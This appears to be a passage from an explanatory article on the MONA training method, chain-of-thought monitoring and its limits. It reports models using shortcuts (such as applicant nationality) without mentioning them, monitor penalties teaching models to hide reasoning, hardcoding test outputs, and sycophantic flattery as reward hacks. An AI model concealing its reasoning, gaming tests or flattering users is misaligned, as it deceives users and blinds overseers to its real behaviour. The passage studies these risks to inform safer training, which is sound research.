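Leaving reasoning unscored removes one reason for a model to hide a shortcut, but it doesn't make the reasoning complete. Even at the start of Google's run, the model failed to mention roughly one shortcut in nine. The model that Arditi and colleagues trained to approve Canadians never gave nationality as a reason, although nothing penalised it for doing so. In the MONA loan task, the researchers once reversed the monitor's penalty by mistake and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still used nationality without mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is because it already tended not to mention nationality before training. So the penalty probably didn't cause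 the concealment in that task, unlike in Google's run.

The outcome reward also still affects the reasoning, so "unscored" only means that the score doesn't depend on what the trace contains.

The case against scoring text is weakest when the text is itself the work. A false line in a written proof is a fault in the work, so penalizing it is like penalizing an action. When an agent writes about a change it is about to make to a program, the text is evidence about the action, and penalizing the text makes that evidence less reliable. The trainer can score the change instead. Mathematical reasoning falls in between, because the final answer may not depend on the lines above it.

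### Mistaken overseers and surprising moves

Step approval is only as reliable as the overseer's judgement. Random mistakes mostly average out over many examples, but training will reinforce whatever exploits a consistent one. MONA doesn't prevent this when a single action is enough to exploit the mistake. In the programming task, the model could have written code in the second step that returned the expected output for each test. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear also earns undeserved approval in a single step.

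Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step cheats are usually easier to detect, and advise trainers to use steps no larger than they can judge accurately. This advice is hard to apply to reasoning models. In MONA, a step ends when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment. A trace of 23,000 tokens and the command that follows it could therefore be one step, and all its tokens would share the same credit. The model could prepare and carry out a cheat within that step. Dividing the trace into smaller steps would require the overseer to judge many more of them, often before their purpose is clear.

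Approval can also limit what a model learns. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that top players at first mistook for a blunder. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have rejected it. Go has an exact reward, so a surprising strategy that wins is a good one. When the reward is flawed, a surprising strategy with a high score could be brilliant or could exploit the flaw, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. MONA discourages both kinds of strategy. A model trained with it could still surpass its overseers, because people can often recognise a good step that they wouldn't have found themselves.

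A trainer can compromise by crediting each step with the next few rewards and then the overseer's approval. In the grid experiment, counting rewards over a longer horizon improved performance but made the cheat more likely. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without cheating. However, the approval was computed from a policy that already did the task properly, which a trainer wouldn't have for a new task. The limit on the horizon is also less strict than it looks. If each step is credited with the next three rewards, the third step is credited with some rewards beyond the first step's limit, and this changes how the agent behaves at the third step, which affects the first step's credit.

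In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they expected that developers could detect and fix reward hacking before it did serious harm. They made an exception where even rare hidden violations would be unacceptable and the developer didn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They also warned that, even for those systems, a developer who includes a monitor's verdict in the reward risks teaching the model to hide its reasoning if reward from the whole run reaches the monitored steps.

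MONA also can't guarantee that a model won't cheat, since the model may have picked up the tendency in earlier training. When a developer switches to MONA, the training reward will probably fall. The developer then needs an independent check, like the thorough tests the researchers withheld in the programming task, to tell whether the model has lost a skill or a way of cheating.
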